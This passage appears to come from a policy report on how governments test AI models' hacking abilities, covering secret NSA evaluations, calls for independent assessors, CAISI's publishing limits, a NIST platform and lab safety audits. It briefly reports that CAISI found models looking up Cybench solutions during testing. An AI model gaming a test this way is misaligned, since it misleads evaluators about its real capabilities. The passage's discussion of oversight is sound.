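If a government keeps its hacking tasks secret, their solutions are less likely to end up in training data, which may have happened with Cybench and ExploitBench. But outside researchers then cannot check whether the tasks resemble real attacks, whether the testers gave models enough time and suitable tools, or whether the threshold makes sense.

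The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. It proposes independent assessments by government-funded research centres, which already have security clearance and do not depend on AI companies for money. This would keep the tests secret while letting people outside the agency look for errors, though it would take more time and resources.

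Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that the NSA was trying out Anthropic's Mythos model, both to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in rival countries' networks. An agency that wants to use a model for attack may judge its dangers differently from one whose only job is to protect the public.

Public evidence from other parts of the government may be shrinking. In June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking about reports that officials had told CAISI, the centre that found models looking up Cybench solutions, to stop publishing its test results. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre has since been renamed CAISSI, and a recent request that its officials report informally to a White House office raised concerns about the centre's independence.

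In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade AI models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If the institute keeps the test data private but publishes its methods and scores, it could reduce contamination without hiding how it reached its conclusions.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed in December to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. For cyber risk, the value of these audits will depend on whether the auditors can see failed tests as well as successful ones, and can question the judgements used to turn test results into a classification.
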